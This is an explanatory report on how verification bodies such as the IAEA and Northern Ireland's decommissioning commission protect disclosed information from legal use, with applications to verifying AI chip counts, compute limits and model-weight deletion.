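# Verification bodies that protect disclosed information from legal use: auditing destruction and limits, from paramilitary arms to AI computing

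## What a verification body does, and why disclosure can be costly

A verification body is an independent organisation that checks whether a party has kept a commitment. The best-known example is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that states do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. A much smaller body oversaw the destruction of paramilitary arms in Northern Ireland. Researchers have since proposed similar bodies for artificial intelligence (AI), which would check whether a company or state had destroyed certain computer chips, deleted a model or kept its computing under an agreed limit.

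All of these bodies depend on information that the party under inspection has and outsiders lack, such as where items are, how many there are and who handled them. Disclosing it can hurt that party, because a prosecutor can use it at trial and a competitor can learn from it. A party that expects this may withhold some or all of the information, leaving the body little to check. Some agreements therefore include legal protection, which is a rule that prevents or restricts legal use of what a party told the body. Legal use means use against that party in criminal, civil or regulatory proceedings.

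### The work of a verification body

*Verification in all its aspects* (UN Office for Disarmament Affairs, 2008), a report by a panel of government experts, defines verification as collecting, collating and analysing information to judge whether a party is complying with its obligations. The work usually begins with a declaration, in which the party states what it holds or has done. The body's inspectors then visit the declared sites, count and measure what they find, and compare the results with the party's records. If the declaration lists 400 items at a site and the inspectors find 400, the declaration is correct about what it lists, though it may be incomplete.

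The body also has to judge whether a declaration is complete, because a list can be accurate in every line and still leave out a warehouse. The IAEA put more weight on this task after uncovering a covert nuclear weapons programme in Iraq in 1991 that it had previously missed. In 1995 its governing board reaffirmed that inspection agreements should serve to verify completeness as well as correctness, according to a timeline of these events by the US Department of Energy (2021). Two years later the board approved a model for additional agreements with states, concluding a programme that, by the IAEA's own account, aimed to give inspectors better means of detecting clandestine activities. IAEA (2013) describes verifying both correctness and completeness as a right and an obligation of the agency.

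Inspectors word completeness findings cautiously because no number of confirmed items can prove that a declaration is complete, while a single hidden item would refute it. According to Hiroshima for Peace's *Hiroshima Report 2024* (2024), the IAEA's most favourable conclusion about a state is that inspectors found "no indication" of diversion, misuse of facilities or undeclared nuclear material. The agency had reached this conclusion for 74 countries as of the end of 2022. Its value depends on how thoroughly the inspectors searched and where the state let them look.

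The body's remaining task is to report its findings to the other parties, though it does not always decide what the findings mean. The UN panel left ultimate responsibility for assessing compliance with the states party to an agreement, even where an international body does the verifying. A report can confirm that a party destroyed its stock without saying where the stock was, but readers have to take more on trust when the report gives less detail.

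### Destruction and continuing limits

Inspectors can confirm that particular items were destroyed by watching the destruction or by examining the remains and records afterwards. This does not establish how many items existed at the start, and destruction without a witness removes much of the evidence along with the danger. South Africa, for example, dismantled its nuclear weapons programme before it joined the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991, so inspectors who arrived later could no longer count the weapons themselves.

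A continuing limit has no such end point, because a party that stayed under a ceiling in March can exceed it in April. The UN panel wanted verification to detect a violation early enough to deny the violator its benefits, and for a limit this means that information has to keep arriving. As an example of how much information that could involve, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* that each AI company keep a database accounting for all the computing it uses. Their sample entries record the user, the type of chip, the hours, the model and the data.

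Auditing destruction and auditing limits tend to expose a party to different people. Records of destroyed weapons concern the past, including who bought the weapons and who used them on whom, and would most obviously interest a prosecutor. A running log of computing shows what a company is currently working on, which would interest a competitor. A party that promises to destroy something and never rebuild it faces both kinds of exposure.

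### What there is to declare in AI

An AI chip is a processor that specialises in the arithmetic AI models need and does many calculations at once. The most common kind is the graphics processing unit, or GPU. Developers install these chips by the thousand in data centres, which supply power and cooling. Counting the chips is feasible because they are physical objects and few firms can make them. According to *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by independent scientists for the UN Scientific Advisory Board, a single manufacturer, TSMC, makes about 90% of the most advanced ones. Inspectors can enter a data centre, count the chips and set up cameras to detect any removal. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) think governments could start on this immediately if inspectors have access. They prefer tracking chips through the supply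 chain to searching for secret data centres, partly because a covert site may be hard to detect and partly because chips at many sites can increasingly work together as if they were at one.

Compute is the processing that the chips do. The unit is either the single arithmetic operation (FLOP, for floating-point operation) or the chip-hour, and one converts into the other. Take a chip that performs 10^15 operations a second, which is a convenient round figure. Ten thousand such chips running for 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, perform at most

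10^4 × 10^15 × 8.64 × 10^6 ≈ 8.6 × 10^25 operations.

The true figure is lower because chips spend part of their time waiting for data. Still, an inspector who knows the number and type of chips can calculate the most computation they could have done. The UN Scientific Advisory Board estimates that the compute used to train frontier models has roughly doubled every six months for a decade. At that rate it quadruples in a year, so a limit that seems generous when negotiators sign it may soon become restrictive.

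A training run produces a model. The developer feeds a very large amount of text or other data through the chips, and the software gradually adjusts billions of numbers until the model predicts the data well. A large run can last for months. Afterwards the same chips can run the finished model for customers, which engineers call inference. This double use is the main difficulty with limits on training, because a count of the chips shows how much a company could have trained but not what it did train. One way to address this is compute accounting, Scher and Thiergart's term for having the data centre keep a registry of what its chips did. Verifiers test the registry, and the operator then has to show that too few unverified chip-hours remain to hide a forbidden run.

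Model weights are the numbers that training produces, saved as a file. A model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, which fits on a portable drive. Anyone with access can copy the file, and nothing in the original shows how many copies exist. When a company deletes a file of weights in front of an inspector, the inspector learns only that this file is gone. Inspectors also struggle to establish that a company has declared all its chips, but they can use factory records, shipments and electricity use as evidence. For weights, most of the problem is establishing that no undeclared copies exist. Scher and Thiergart therefore focus on prevention, with security strong enough to keep the weights from leaving a data centre and close monitoring of that data centre.

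No international body appears to enforce a limit on compute as of late November 2026. According to Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*, the US and Chinese governments have so far refused to slow AI through regulation. On 19 November, President Trump told an Asia-Pacific summit that the United States opposes any "globalist regulation" of the technology (News, *US opposes ‘globalist regulation’ of AI, Trump tells APEC summit in China*, 2026). In September, US and Chinese officials discussed an emergency mechanism for notifying each other of serious AI incidents, but even that had not started operating by mid-November (VOA, *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting*, 2026).

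### Who would disclose, and whom they fear

A state might declare the data centres its agencies run, and a company might declare its chips and training runs. Employees might also disclose information, with or without their employer's approval. The UN Scientific Advisory Board lists whistleblower protections among four ways of verifying what AI developers do, and Scher and Thiergart expect whistleblower programmes and interviews to work for a wide range of claims. But a rule that protects the company may not protect an employee who discloses. She can lose her job or be sued over a confidentiality agreement, and she may have signed the false statement herself.

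Some of this disclosure would be voluntary. No US federal law requires AI developers to report safety incidents or dangerous capabilities to the government, though some states have such laws, according to *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco*, an article in the Slovenian newspaper *Delo*. When a company isn't required to disclose information, the consequences it expects from disclosing matter more, and those depend on who receives the information.

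Legal protection is meant for disclosures that courts and regulators could otherwise use to convict, fine, award damages or withdraw a licence. Without it, a declaration that a site existed and went unreported is close to a confession.

Rivals can use disclosed information to do harm without any legal proceedings. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, observes that states fear other states will exploit vulnerabilities in their industrial or military systems, while companies fear that competitors will learn the insights behind their advantage. The UN Scientific Advisory Board warns that disclosing even the location or capacity of a computing site could inadvertently reveal other information of strategic value.

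The public is a looser group of customers, investors, neighbours and voters, who can withdraw their business or press politicians to act. This is a practical concern for data centres, whose construction has met well-publicised opposition in Canada and the United States (Global News, *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?*).

A rule that keeps a disclosure out of court does little to limit what other audiences learn from it. Suppose an agreement obliges companies to declare every data centre above a certain size, and makes the declarations inadmissible, so nobody may use them in court as evidence against the company. A company that has declared four data centres adds a fifth in its next declaration, with 20,000 chips, which has been running for a year. A competitor who reads the declaration can still do the multiplication above and conclude that the site may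 have performed up to 6 × 10^26 operations, far more than anyone thought the company had performed. Customers learn that the earlier declarations were false, and people who live nearby learn what the building is for.

If the body instead promises to keep the site's location and size from competitors, and publishes only that the company has amended its declaration, rivals learn little. But a promise of confidentiality does not by itself stop a regulator with the power to demand documents, and readers who learn only that the declaration changed may suspect something worse than the truth. Information also passes between these audiences. Court hearings are often public, so legal use can reveal technical details to competitors and the press, and a press report can prompt an investigation.

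The body will want to know why the fifth site was missing. The UN panel recommended advice and help for inadvertent non-compliance, and stronger measures where a deliberate breach threatens the security of others. But showing that an omission was inadvertent can require more disclosure than admitting it. Perhaps the company acquired the site when it bought another firm, and somebody forgot to add it to the list. To show this, the company has to hand over contracts, emails and the names of employees, which are more useful to a prosecutor or a competitor than the declaration was.

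Roughly, the company is better off declaring the site only if the cost of declaring it, D, is less than p × F, where p is the chance that someone else discovers it and F is the cost if they do. (Silence may carry some cost even without discovery since, as the panel noted, reluctant participation in verification can arouse suspicion.) Suppose D is 100, with 50 from courts and regulators, 30 from rivals and 20 from the public, while discovery would cost 200 and has a 30% chance of happening. The expected cost of silence is 60, so the company keeps quiet. Full legal protection lowers D to 50, which makes declaring the better choice. If rivals account for 70 instead of 30, the same protection lowers D only to 90, and the company still leaves the fifth data centre off the list.

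## How paramilitary arms were destroyed in Northern Ireland under legal protection

For about thirty years from the late 1960s, republican paramilitaries fought to take Northern Ireland out of the United Kingdom and loyalist paramilitaries fought to keep it in. The largest republican group was the Provisional Irish Republican Army (IRA), and the main loyalist groups were the Ulster Volunteer Force (UVF) and the Ulster Defence Association (UDA). Both sides declared ceasefires in 1994 but kept their weapons. Giving them up carried a legal risk, because possession alone was a crime and a fingerprint, or the marks a barrel leaves on a bullet, could link someone to a killing.

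In late 1995 the British and Irish governments asked a panel under the former US senator George Mitchell how paramilitary groups might disarm. The panel, formally the International Body on Arms Decommissioning (1996), recommended that an independent commission acceptable to all parties verify the destruction of the arms. It also recommended that the two states not prosecute people for possessing the arms they gave up, that nobody examine those arms forensically, and that courts not admit information from the process as evidence. The panel added that the procedure should not require any party to be seen to surrender, and this proved at least as important as the legal protections.

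Both parliaments passed laws along these lines in 1997. That August, the two governments agreed to create the Independent International Commission on Decommissioning (IICD), which started work in September. Its members were General John de Chastelain of Canada, Brigadier Tauno Nieminen of Finland and an American diplomat, first Donald Johnson and later Andrew Sens.

### The protections in law

The UK's *Northern Ireland Arms Decommissioning Act 1997* left the details to a scheme that the Secretary of State for Northern Ireland would draw up. Section 3 lists four methods, and any scheme had to allow at least one of them. A group could transfer its arms to the IICD or to someone the government designated, leave them somewhere for collection, tell the IICD where to find them, or destroy them itself.

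Section 10 defines destruction loosely, as making an article permanently inaccessible or unusable. Filling a bunker of rifles with concrete would seem to qualify. Mitchell's panel had recommended complete destruction, by means such as cutting up guns and detonating explosives. The looser wording gave the groups more methods to choose from. It also made later checks harder, because an inspector can examine a severed barrel years afterwards, but a buried rifle may have been dug up by then.

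Section 4 is an amnesty, so it bars prosecution whatever evidence exists. It covers only listed offences committed in accordance with a scheme. A man who drove rifles to a collection point would commit several of these offences, such as possessing firearms without a certificate and carrying them in a public place. The list also includes handling stolen goods, withholding information about terrorism and even directing a terrorist organisation, but not murder or causing an explosion. The amnesty would protect the driver from prosecution for the journey, but not for anything he might have done with the rifles earlier.

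The amnesty was also temporary. Ministers could extend it by up to a year at a time with Parliament's approval, but at first not beyond February 2002. Later legislation allowed further extensions, and the amnesty ended in February 2010.

Section 5 restricts evidence, so it helped people who stood trial for crimes outside the amnesty, including murder. In criminal proceedings, no court may admit a decommissioned article, information derived from it, or evidence of anything done or any information obtained under a scheme. However, the accused may use such evidence in his own defence. An article also loses its protection in a trial for a crime committed with it, or in relation to it, after it was handed over. If a thief had stolen a rifle from the IICD's store and shot someone with it, prosecutors could have produced the rifle in court. Section 5 does not mention civil proceedings, so it would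 not have stopped a bereaved family from using such evidence in a suit for damages.

Even when a disclosure can't be used as evidence, investigators may still use it to find other evidence, which is called derivative use. Suppose a laboratory lifted a fingerprint from a decommissioned rifle. The print would be inadmissible in a criminal court, but detectives could use it to decide whose house to search, and it is less clear whether section 5 would exclude what they found there. Section 6 prevented this by forbidding anyone who received a decommissioned article to run any test or procedure to discover what people had done with it, who had been near it, where it had been, when or where it was made, or what it was made of. The safety exceptions allowed checks on whether an article was or contained explosive or ammunition, how much was present, and whether it was safe to move. Investigators could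 also run tests for an offence committed after the hand-over.

The ban made verification harder. In September 2005 de Chastelain told reporters that he and Nieminen had handled every weapon to identify it, but that the legislation barred them from recording serial numbers. CAIN's *Transcript of Press Conference given by the Independent International Commission on Decommissioning* (2005), in an Ulster University archive on the conflict, records a question about whether the commissioners had seen guns smuggled from Florida in 1999. Nieminen could answer only that one cannot tell a modern pistol's date from its condition and make. Serial numbers might have shown which known shipments had been handed in, and might also have led the police to the buyers.

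Republican groups had arms caches on both sides of the Irish border, so the protection had to apply in both states. Section 6 of Ireland's *Decommissioning Act, 1997* contains both the ban on testing and the rule on evidence. It bans forensic examination and testing in general, whereas the British section lists forbidden purposes, but the exceptions for safety and later offences are much the same. The evidence rule bars only the state from using the material in a prosecution, so the accused can still use it. The British Act achieves the same result through an exception.

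Article 8 of the British and Irish Governments' *Agreement on Independent International Commission on Decommissioning* (1997) prohibited members, staff, advisers and agents from disclosing anything they learned in their work unless the IICD authorised it. This covered a commissioner telling a journalist or a police officer what he had seen, which neither evidence rule prevented. The Irish Government's *Privileges and Immunities Order* (1997) protected the IICD's files by giving it immunity from legal process and making its archives inviolable. The IICD could waive these immunities.

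### The stages of a decommissioning event

The *Initial Report* of the Independent International Commission on Decommissioning (IICD), from November 1997, set out how the new body expected to work. Nobody it had consulted believed that paramilitaries would hand over their arms. Most expected the groups either to reveal where the arms were or to destroy the arms themselves while the IICD verified the result. The report divided a decommissioning event into four phases.

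In the contact phase, the IICD would meet an authorised representative of the group, who would state the type of arms, their number or weight, their general condition, the method of disposal, and whether anyone from the group would attend. The group could suggest the time and place. The representative's statement was in effect a declaration, but it covered only a single event, and the procedure never required the group to list everything it held.

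The deployment phase began once the IICD had confirmed that the signal to proceed was genuine. The commission would notify officials in the state where the event was to take place, assemble bomb-disposal and security staff, and travel to the site with equipment such as weighing scales, a satellite positioning device and cutting machinery. At least one commissioner or staff member would attend every event. The governments could lend technicians, provided the technicians did not reveal what they learned.

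Verification and destruction made up the third phase. For each event the IICD planned to record:

- the type and make of weapons, including explosives
- the quantity of ammunition and explosives
- the name of the group
- the date, time and place

The list left out individuals' names and the weapons' histories. After recording the items, the team would destroy them on the spot or move them to a firing range or smelter. For a firearm, the report suggested cutting the barrel in several places with an acetylene torch and cutting the trigger mechanism and breech block in half.

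Arms were to remain under the IICD's control from the moment a group made them available until the IICD certified their destruction. The IICD strongly preferred to destroy items on the day it received them. If it could not, it would arrange storage at a guarded site, with its own staff present 24 hours a day. Unbroken custody meant that the items destroyed were the ones the team had counted. It also let the IICD confirm that nobody had run a forbidden test on them in between, which mattered more to the paramilitaries.

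In the last phase, the team would leave the site safely, evaluate the event, and report to the governments, the negotiators and the public. The plan did not specify how much detail the public would get.

### Inspecting arms dumps without destroying them

By the spring of 2000 the IRA had still not destroyed any of its arms. On 6 May it pledged to put them "completely and verifiably" beyond use and offered, as an interim step, to let outsiders inspect some of its dumps and confirm that the arms stayed there. The inspectors were Martti Ahtisaari, a former president of Finland, and Cyril Ramaphosa, a leading negotiator in South Africa's transition from apartheid.

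Ahtisaari and Ramaphosa first inspected the dumps in June 2000. Their *Report on the First Inspection of IRA Weapons Dumps* (2000) described a substantial amount of weapons and explosives in safe storage. They had also taken steps, which they did not describe, to ensure they would detect any use of the contents. They returned in October and, after a third inspection in May 2001, confirmed that nobody had tampered with the dumps (Ahtisaari and Ramaphosa, 2001).

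These inspections confirmed non-use, a limit that continues over time, so the inspectors had to return and needed some way of telling whether anyone had disturbed a dump. They did not need to know how many weapons the IRA owned, and their reports gave no locations. The assurance covered only the dumps that the IRA had chosen to show, so a clean result did not rule out the use of guns from elsewhere. It would also have become out of date if the visits had stopped. The IRA could still take its weapons back, but it would have been found out.

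That may have appealed to a group unwilling to destroy its arms before it saw what politics would bring. Through the inspections, the IRA also began dealing regularly with outsiders who kept its secrets, about sixteen months before it destroyed any arms.

### What the groups destroyed, and when

The IRA first decommissioned arms in October 2001, putting them beyond use itself while the IICD watched. In *The commission's statement*, Nieminen, de Chastelain and Sens called the event significant and confirmed that the material included arms, ammunition and explosives. They declined to give further details because, they said, details would not help to put the remaining arms beyond use. The IRA decommissioned more arms in April 2002 and October 2003, according to CAIN's *Reports and Statements by the Independent International Commission on Decommissioning (IICD)* (2011).

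The IRA's 2003 act of decommissioning was part of a sequence meant to restore Northern Ireland's devolved government. The journalist Brian Rowan recounts in *Impossible Peace 2* that David Trimble, leader of the Ulster Unionists, demanded to know what the IRA had destroyed. (Unionists want Northern Ireland to remain in the United Kingdom.) The IICD could not tell him because it had promised confidentiality, and the initiative collapsed. The IICD had verified the destruction, but its report contained too little for the people who had to act on it.

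On 28 July 2005 the IRA ordered an end to its armed campaign and told all its units to dump their arms. Its statement, which The Open University reproduces, invited one Protestant and one Catholic witness to attend the destruction. The witnesses were Harold Good, a former president of the Methodist Church in Ireland, and Alec Reid, a Catholic priest. The final acts of destruction ran from 17 to 25 September, with working days that de Chastelain said lasted from six in the morning until late at night.

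The IICD reported on 26 September that it had verified the disposal of very large quantities of arms. *Decommissioning of IRA Weapons* (Nieminen, de Chastelain and Sens, 2005) listed categories including rifles, machine guns, mortars, missiles, handguns and explosives, but gave no numbers. The commissioners had compiled a single inventory, which incorporated those from the three earlier events and was consistent with estimates that the security forces of both states had supplied in 2004. They believed that the arms represented "the totality of the IRA's arsenal". The republican newspaper Phoblacht, in *Clergymen "utterly certain" of IRA move* (2005), quoted the two clergymen as "certain, utterly certain" that the report was accurate. They had spent many days watching de Chastelain work, so they were good witnesses to what the IRA had destroyed, but they could not have seen any arms it might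 have kept.

The loyalist groups decommissioned their arms later. The UVF put arms beyond use in 2009, and the IICD issued a statement on the UDA's decommissioning on 6 January 2010. Two smaller republican organisations, the Irish National Liberation Army and the Official IRA, followed on 8 February. The IICD dissolved on 31 March 2011.

The British and Irish governments published the final report of the Independent International Commission on Decommissioning (IICD) in July 2011. The report contained no inventory of the arms, and the governments had not received one either. Owen Paterson (2011), in *Written Ministerial Statement Final Report of the Independent International Commission on Decommissioning*, told Parliament that the IICD had arranged for the US State Department to hold the records. According to the Irish government's account, MerrionStreet.ie's *Minister Shatter publishes the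 Final Report of Independent International Commission on Decommissioning*, the two governments can have the record released whenever they consider it appropriate.

### Objections to the secrecy

Critics complained above all that they had to take the IICD's word. The IICD knew of no photographs of the destruction, and it published neither a count nor a description of the method. Ian Paisley, who led the Democratic Unionist Party (DUP), accused de Chastelain of failing to deal with "the vital numerics of decommissioning". The witnesses did little to satisfy him. The IRA had invited them, and Rowan notes that the DUP's preferred witness was not there.

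De Chastelain partly agreed with the critics. He told the press conference that more openness would have been better for the IICD and that he had been urging it on the IRA for years. But the IRA had ruled out photographs, and he did not think any decommissioning would have happened without confidentiality. He said the IICD was withholding the inventory because each side was reluctant to be seen disarming faster than the other. It had agreed to give the lists to the two governments only when the whole process was complete. He said they would be made available eventually, "and you can see for yourself".

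The IICD withheld the details of what the groups had handed over. By 2011 the commissioners had concluded that publishing them could encourage attacks on groups that had taken risks for peace, and could deter groups from handing over any arms that came to light later. Both dangers were plausible while armed groups were still active. But the IICD had asked sceptics to wait for this evidence, and unionists objected when it was withheld. *Weapons and security bodies are decommissioned* (2011), published by the partisan republican site Irish Republican News, quotes First Minister Peter Robinson insisting on the public's right to know what the groups had handed over. Jim Allister, leader of a smaller unionist party, called the process a "decommissioning con job".

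The secrecy about quantities came from the IRA's terms for taking part, not from the two Acts. The Acts kept evidence out of criminal trials and stopped forensic tests, but they did not forbid anyone to photograph a severed rifle or publish a total, and Article 8 left disclosure to the IICD's discretion. The IRA's terms had more to do with how the public would see the destruction than with the risk of prosecution, because a photograph of cut-up rifles would look like surrender even if no court could admit it. De Chastelain explained that some in the IRA did not accept that they had been defeated and would not submit to blame or humiliation.

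### The dispute over retained arms

The IICD had more difficulty establishing whether the IRA had given up all its arms. The British Act gave it no power to search premises or compel anyone to speak, and the commissioners conceded that they could not know whether the IRA had kept something back. De Chastelain gave several reasons for believing it had not. The IRA's representative had told him so, and the inventory fitted the estimates. Much of the ammunition was still sealed in its makers' boxes, but a lot arrived loose, in belts or as single rounds of many sizes, as if someone had gathered it from individuals and scattered hiding places. He had also heard second-hand, from the security forces, that IRA members had been searching the country for weapons. Finally, the discovery of a large hidden stock would wreck what he took the IRA to be trying to achieve.

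None of this is proof, and the estimates were weaker evidence than the word "consistent" suggests, because they were ranges. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the security forces estimated that the IRA had between 800 and 1,200 rifles, and the IICD counted 1,000. The count is consistent with the estimate, yet the IRA could have owned 1,200 rifles and kept 200. In general, if U is the top of the range and n is the count, a party can hide up to U − n items without arousing suspicion, even when the range is right.

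The range could also be wrong. De Chastelain said that the security forces had produced the estimates in September 2003 and that about 10,000 rounds of ammunition were found in Belfast the following month. Some weapons had gone to breakaway groups, and others had disappeared when the only person who knew their location died. He doubted that even some of the paramilitaries knew exactly what they had. A reporter suggested that it would be more convincing to announce that the governments believed there were three tonnes of the explosive Semtex and that the IICD had destroyed three tonnes. De Chastelain replied that nobody could say this because the governments did not know the exact figure. He would not disclose the official ranges, which he had received in confidence. However, BBC News' *IRA Guns* (2005) reported that he had strongly suggested that the assessments in *Jane's Intelligence Review*,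 which drew on security estimates, were accurate.

In January 2006, within four months of the IICD's September assessment, security sources in Northern Ireland told the IICD that individuals and groups within the IRA had kept a range of arms, including handguns. The sources did not indicate that the quantities were substantial or that the leadership had approved. The Irish Times' *Report of the Independent International Commission on Decommissioning* gives the IICD's response in full. The IICD consulted senior officers of the Garda, the Irish police, whose sources had produced no intelligence of retained arms. It then went back to the IRA's representative, who denied the claim and later reported that the leadership had questioned each of its commanders. All said they had given up everything under their control. The IICD concluded that, without evidence to the contrary, its September assessment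 still stood.

The Garda's view was of some use as evidence because it came from a separate intelligence service. The commanders' answers were less reliable, since anyone who had kept guns against orders had an obvious reason to lie about it to the people who gave the orders.

The Independent Monitoring Commission, which reported on paramilitary activity, did not share the IICD's confidence. Extracts in The Irish Times' *IMC report on IRA and loyalist groups* refer to reports of retained material that went beyond a few personal handguns or items whose location nobody remembered. The Irish Times' *De Chastelain disagrees with IMC on republican weapons* noted that the two commissions' findings came out at about the same time. This left the public with contradictory official accounts. In April the Independent Monitoring Commission (2006) moved closer to the IICD's position. It judged that any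 retained arms would have been withheld locally, despite the leadership's instructions, and observed that the leadership had claimed only to have decommissioned the arms under its control.

On that reading, the IRA leadership could have kept its promise while some members still had guns. The IICD had also allowed for lost weapons, both at the press conference and in its January report. But in its written finding of September 2005 it had used the word "totality", a much stronger claim than the IAEA's "no indication".

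Later assessments indicate that most of the weapons were decommissioned, but that the IICD was somewhat too sure about the rest. PSNI (2015), an assessment by the Police Service of Northern Ireland and the security service MI5, found that the paramilitary groups had decommissioned most but not all of their weapons. It noted earlier reports that members of the UVF, the UDA and the IRA might have retained some. A government statement of the same month, in CAIN (2015), reports the judgement that the IRA still had access to some weapons but had not procured new ones in an organised way since 2011.

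### How much the political settlement explains

The British Act became law in February 1997. The IRA first decommissioned arms more than four and a half years later and finished more than eight and a half years after the Act. The law offered much the same protection throughout, so it cannot explain why the IRA started in 2001 rather than 1998, or why it finished in 2005.

Politics explains the timing much better. Mitchell's panel had already concluded in 1996 that the paramilitaries would not give up any arms before all-party negotiations, whatever the procedure. Those negotiations produced the Good Friday Agreement of 1998, which provided for unionists and nationalists to share power. The IRA's offer of May 2000 cited statements that the two governments had made the day before. Its final acts of disarmament came within two months of its decision to end the armed campaign, which removed most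 of the military reason for keeping an arsenal.

The loyalist groups had the same legal protection but disarmed on a different timetable. Around the start of 2006, the IICD met the UDA's political representatives and learned that the UDA would address its weapons if the British government dealt satisfactorily with its community's economic concerns. The smaller Loyalist Volunteer Force also wanted assurances for its community. In April 2006 a masked UVF spokesman told Rowan that decommissioning was "not a word that we use in our vocabulary". By Rowan's account, the UVF feared that London and Dublin would impose joint rule if talks failed, and it stalled until the spring of 2007, when Paisley agreed to share power with Martin McGuinness of Sinn Féin, the republican party close to the IRA. The UVF then took two more years to disarm.

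The protections may still have been needed, because a group that has decided to disarm may hesitate if its members expect to be arrested at the collection point. The UDA, the Irish National Liberation Army and the Official IRA all completed acts of decommissioning in the final weeks before the amnesty ended in February 2010. This timing is some evidence that they valued the amnesty, but groups that had already decided to disarm could also have left it until the deadline. No major group disarmed without the protection of the Acts, so Northern Ireland has no comparison case.

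## The kinds of legal protection, told apart

When Northern Ireland's paramilitaries gave up their arms, the 1997 Acts and related instruments protected them in several ways at once, so it is hard to tell from the decommissioning how much each protection mattered. Courts and commissions have used most of these protections separately in other settings, sometimes in dealing with killings from the same conflict.

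### Secrecy

A promise of secrecy commits whoever receives information not to pass it on. A duty of secrecy requires the same thing, but a statute or treaty imposes it, often with a criminal penalty. Both forbid the recipient to volunteer the information. A court can still order the recipient to hand it over unless a law, not just a private contract, forbids the order.

Boston College, a private university in Massachusetts, made promises of this kind to former paramilitaries. Between 2001 and 2006, its Belfast Project recorded their accounts of the conflict for future historians. The journalist Ed Moloney directed the project, and Anthony McIntyre, a former IRA member, interviewed the republicans. The interviewees signed agreements that closed the tapes to everyone else until their deaths unless they approved access in writing. Moloney's own contract with the college guaranteed these conditions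 only as far as American law allowed, but the interviewees' agreements omitted that limit.

In 2011 the US Department of Justice subpoenaed tapes on behalf of the police in Northern Ireland, who were investigating the murder of Jean McConville, whom the IRA had abducted in 1972, killed and secretly buried. The British authorities made their request under a mutual legal assistance treaty, by which two states agree to gather evidence for each other. Moloney and McIntyre argued that handing over the tapes would break the promises and put people in danger. The federal appeals court in Boston rejected this argument in 2012. It relied on *Branzburg v. Hayes* (1972), in which the Supreme Court had held that reporters must answer a grand jury's questions about crimes even if they promised their sources confidentiality. The college appealed separately, and in 2013 the same court cut the number of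 interviews it had to surrender from 85 to 11, but it did so because the others had too little to do with the murder.

The police used what they received. In 2014 they arrested Gerry Adams, the president of Sinn Féin, who denied any part in the killing, and released him without charge after four days. Prosecutors charged another republican, Ivor Bell, with soliciting the murder. When the case reached a Belfast court in 2019, the judge excluded the tapes as unreliable, and the jury cleared Bell. The judge reasoned in part that someone who believes his account will stay secret until he dies is free to lie and exaggerate as well as to be candid. A verification body that relies on confidential accounts has the same problem, so it needs some physical way to check them.

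### Immunity of the body and its archives

If a body has immunity from legal process, no court can order it to produce documents. If its archives are inviolable, officials may not search or seize them. The IICD had both protections in Ireland. If a body with the same status in American law had held the Belfast Project tapes, the subpoena would have failed.

Such immunity depends on each state's own law. A state usually grants it to carry out a treaty, and courts in a country that has made no such commitment can ignore it. The immunity also belongs to the body, so people who gave the body information cannot stop it from waiving the immunity.

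More seriously, the immunity covers only the body's own files, not the same facts held elsewhere. A company that gives an inspector a list of its chips will normally keep a copy, and a prosecutor can subpoena that copy or question the employee who compiled it. A leaked copy may also be usable as evidence. In a case about a marine reserve around the Chagos Islands, a claimant wanted to rely on a cable from the US embassy in London that WikiLeaks had published. Diplomatic archives are inviolable wherever they are, but the UK Supreme Court held in 2018 that he could use the cable as evidence. The judges gave different reasons, one of which was that worldwide publication had ended whatever inviolability the document once had.

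### Inadmissibility

A rule of inadmissibility binds the court no matter who holds the information or how they got it, so it covers copies and leaks that an archive's immunity does not. But it takes effect only at the hearing, only in the kinds of proceedings it names, and only in the courts of the state that enacted it. It also permits derivative use unless the law separately bars it.

The Independent Commission for the Location of Victims' Remains has worked under such a rule since 1999. The British and Irish governments created it by treaty to recover the bodies of people whom republican paramilitaries had killed and buried in secret. It depends on much the same bargain as a verification body, because the person who knows where a grave is may have dug it. It is not itself a verification body, since it doesn't check whether anyone has kept a commitment.

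Information given to the remains commission is inadmissible in criminal proceedings, and so is any evidence obtained directly or indirectly from that information. The legislation also restricts forensic testing and keeps the information secret. The commission may tell the family only that it has received information and where the body reportedly lies. The killing remains a crime, and prosecutors can bring a case with evidence from other sources, so the protection is not an amnesty.

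McConville's case shows the limit of the protection. The IRA told the commission that her body was at Templetown beach in County Louth, but searchers found nothing. In August 2003 it was found by accident at Shelling Hill beach, a short distance away. Because the discovery did not result from the commission's information, the evidence rule did not cover it and the murder inquiry could continue. That inquiry led to the Boston College subpoenas eight years later.

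By June 2017, 13 of the 16 people on the commission's list had been found. Two of the 13 do not count towards its record, because McConville was found by chance and Eugene Simons was found in 1984, before the commission existed. That leaves at most eleven recoveries in eighteen years. Some of the information was imprecise. Searches for Danny McIlhone in the Wicklow Mountains failed in 1999 and 2000 and succeeded only in 2008. The three people still missing were Joseph Lynskey, Columba McVeigh and Robert Nairac.

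The last of those recoveries, in 2017, was of Seamus Ruddy, whose killers had buried him in France. The 1999 legislation binds courts in the United Kingdom and Ireland, so a French court would have decided for itself whether to admit the evidence.

### Bars on derivative use

Suppose a company tells a verification body that it opened an undeclared data centre in March, and the disclosure's only legal protection is that it is inadmissible in court. An investigator who sees the disclosure can still obtain the site's electricity bills and use those as evidence. A bar on derivative use would exclude the bills too.

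The leading American case is *Kastigar v. United States* (1972). Under the Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution, nobody has to give evidence against himself in a criminal case. A 1970 federal statute still lets prosecutors compel a witness to testify, as long as they do not use the testimony or anything derived from it against him. Charles Kastigar and another witness refused to answer a grand jury's questions on those terms. They argued that the government could compel them to testify only if it agreed not to prosecute them at all for the events they would describe, a protection known as transactional immunity.

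The Supreme Court ruled against them by five votes to two. The majority reasoned that the Fifth Amendment protects a person from being convicted by his own words. If prosecutors can use neither his testimony nor the leads it provides, he is in substantially the same position as if he had stayed silent. The government may still prosecute him, but it has to prove that its evidence comes from a source wholly independent of the testimony. Justice Thurgood Marshall, dissenting, doubted that this would work, because only the authorities know how they obtained a piece of evidence, and even an honest prosecutor may not know what prompted a colleague to look in a particular place.

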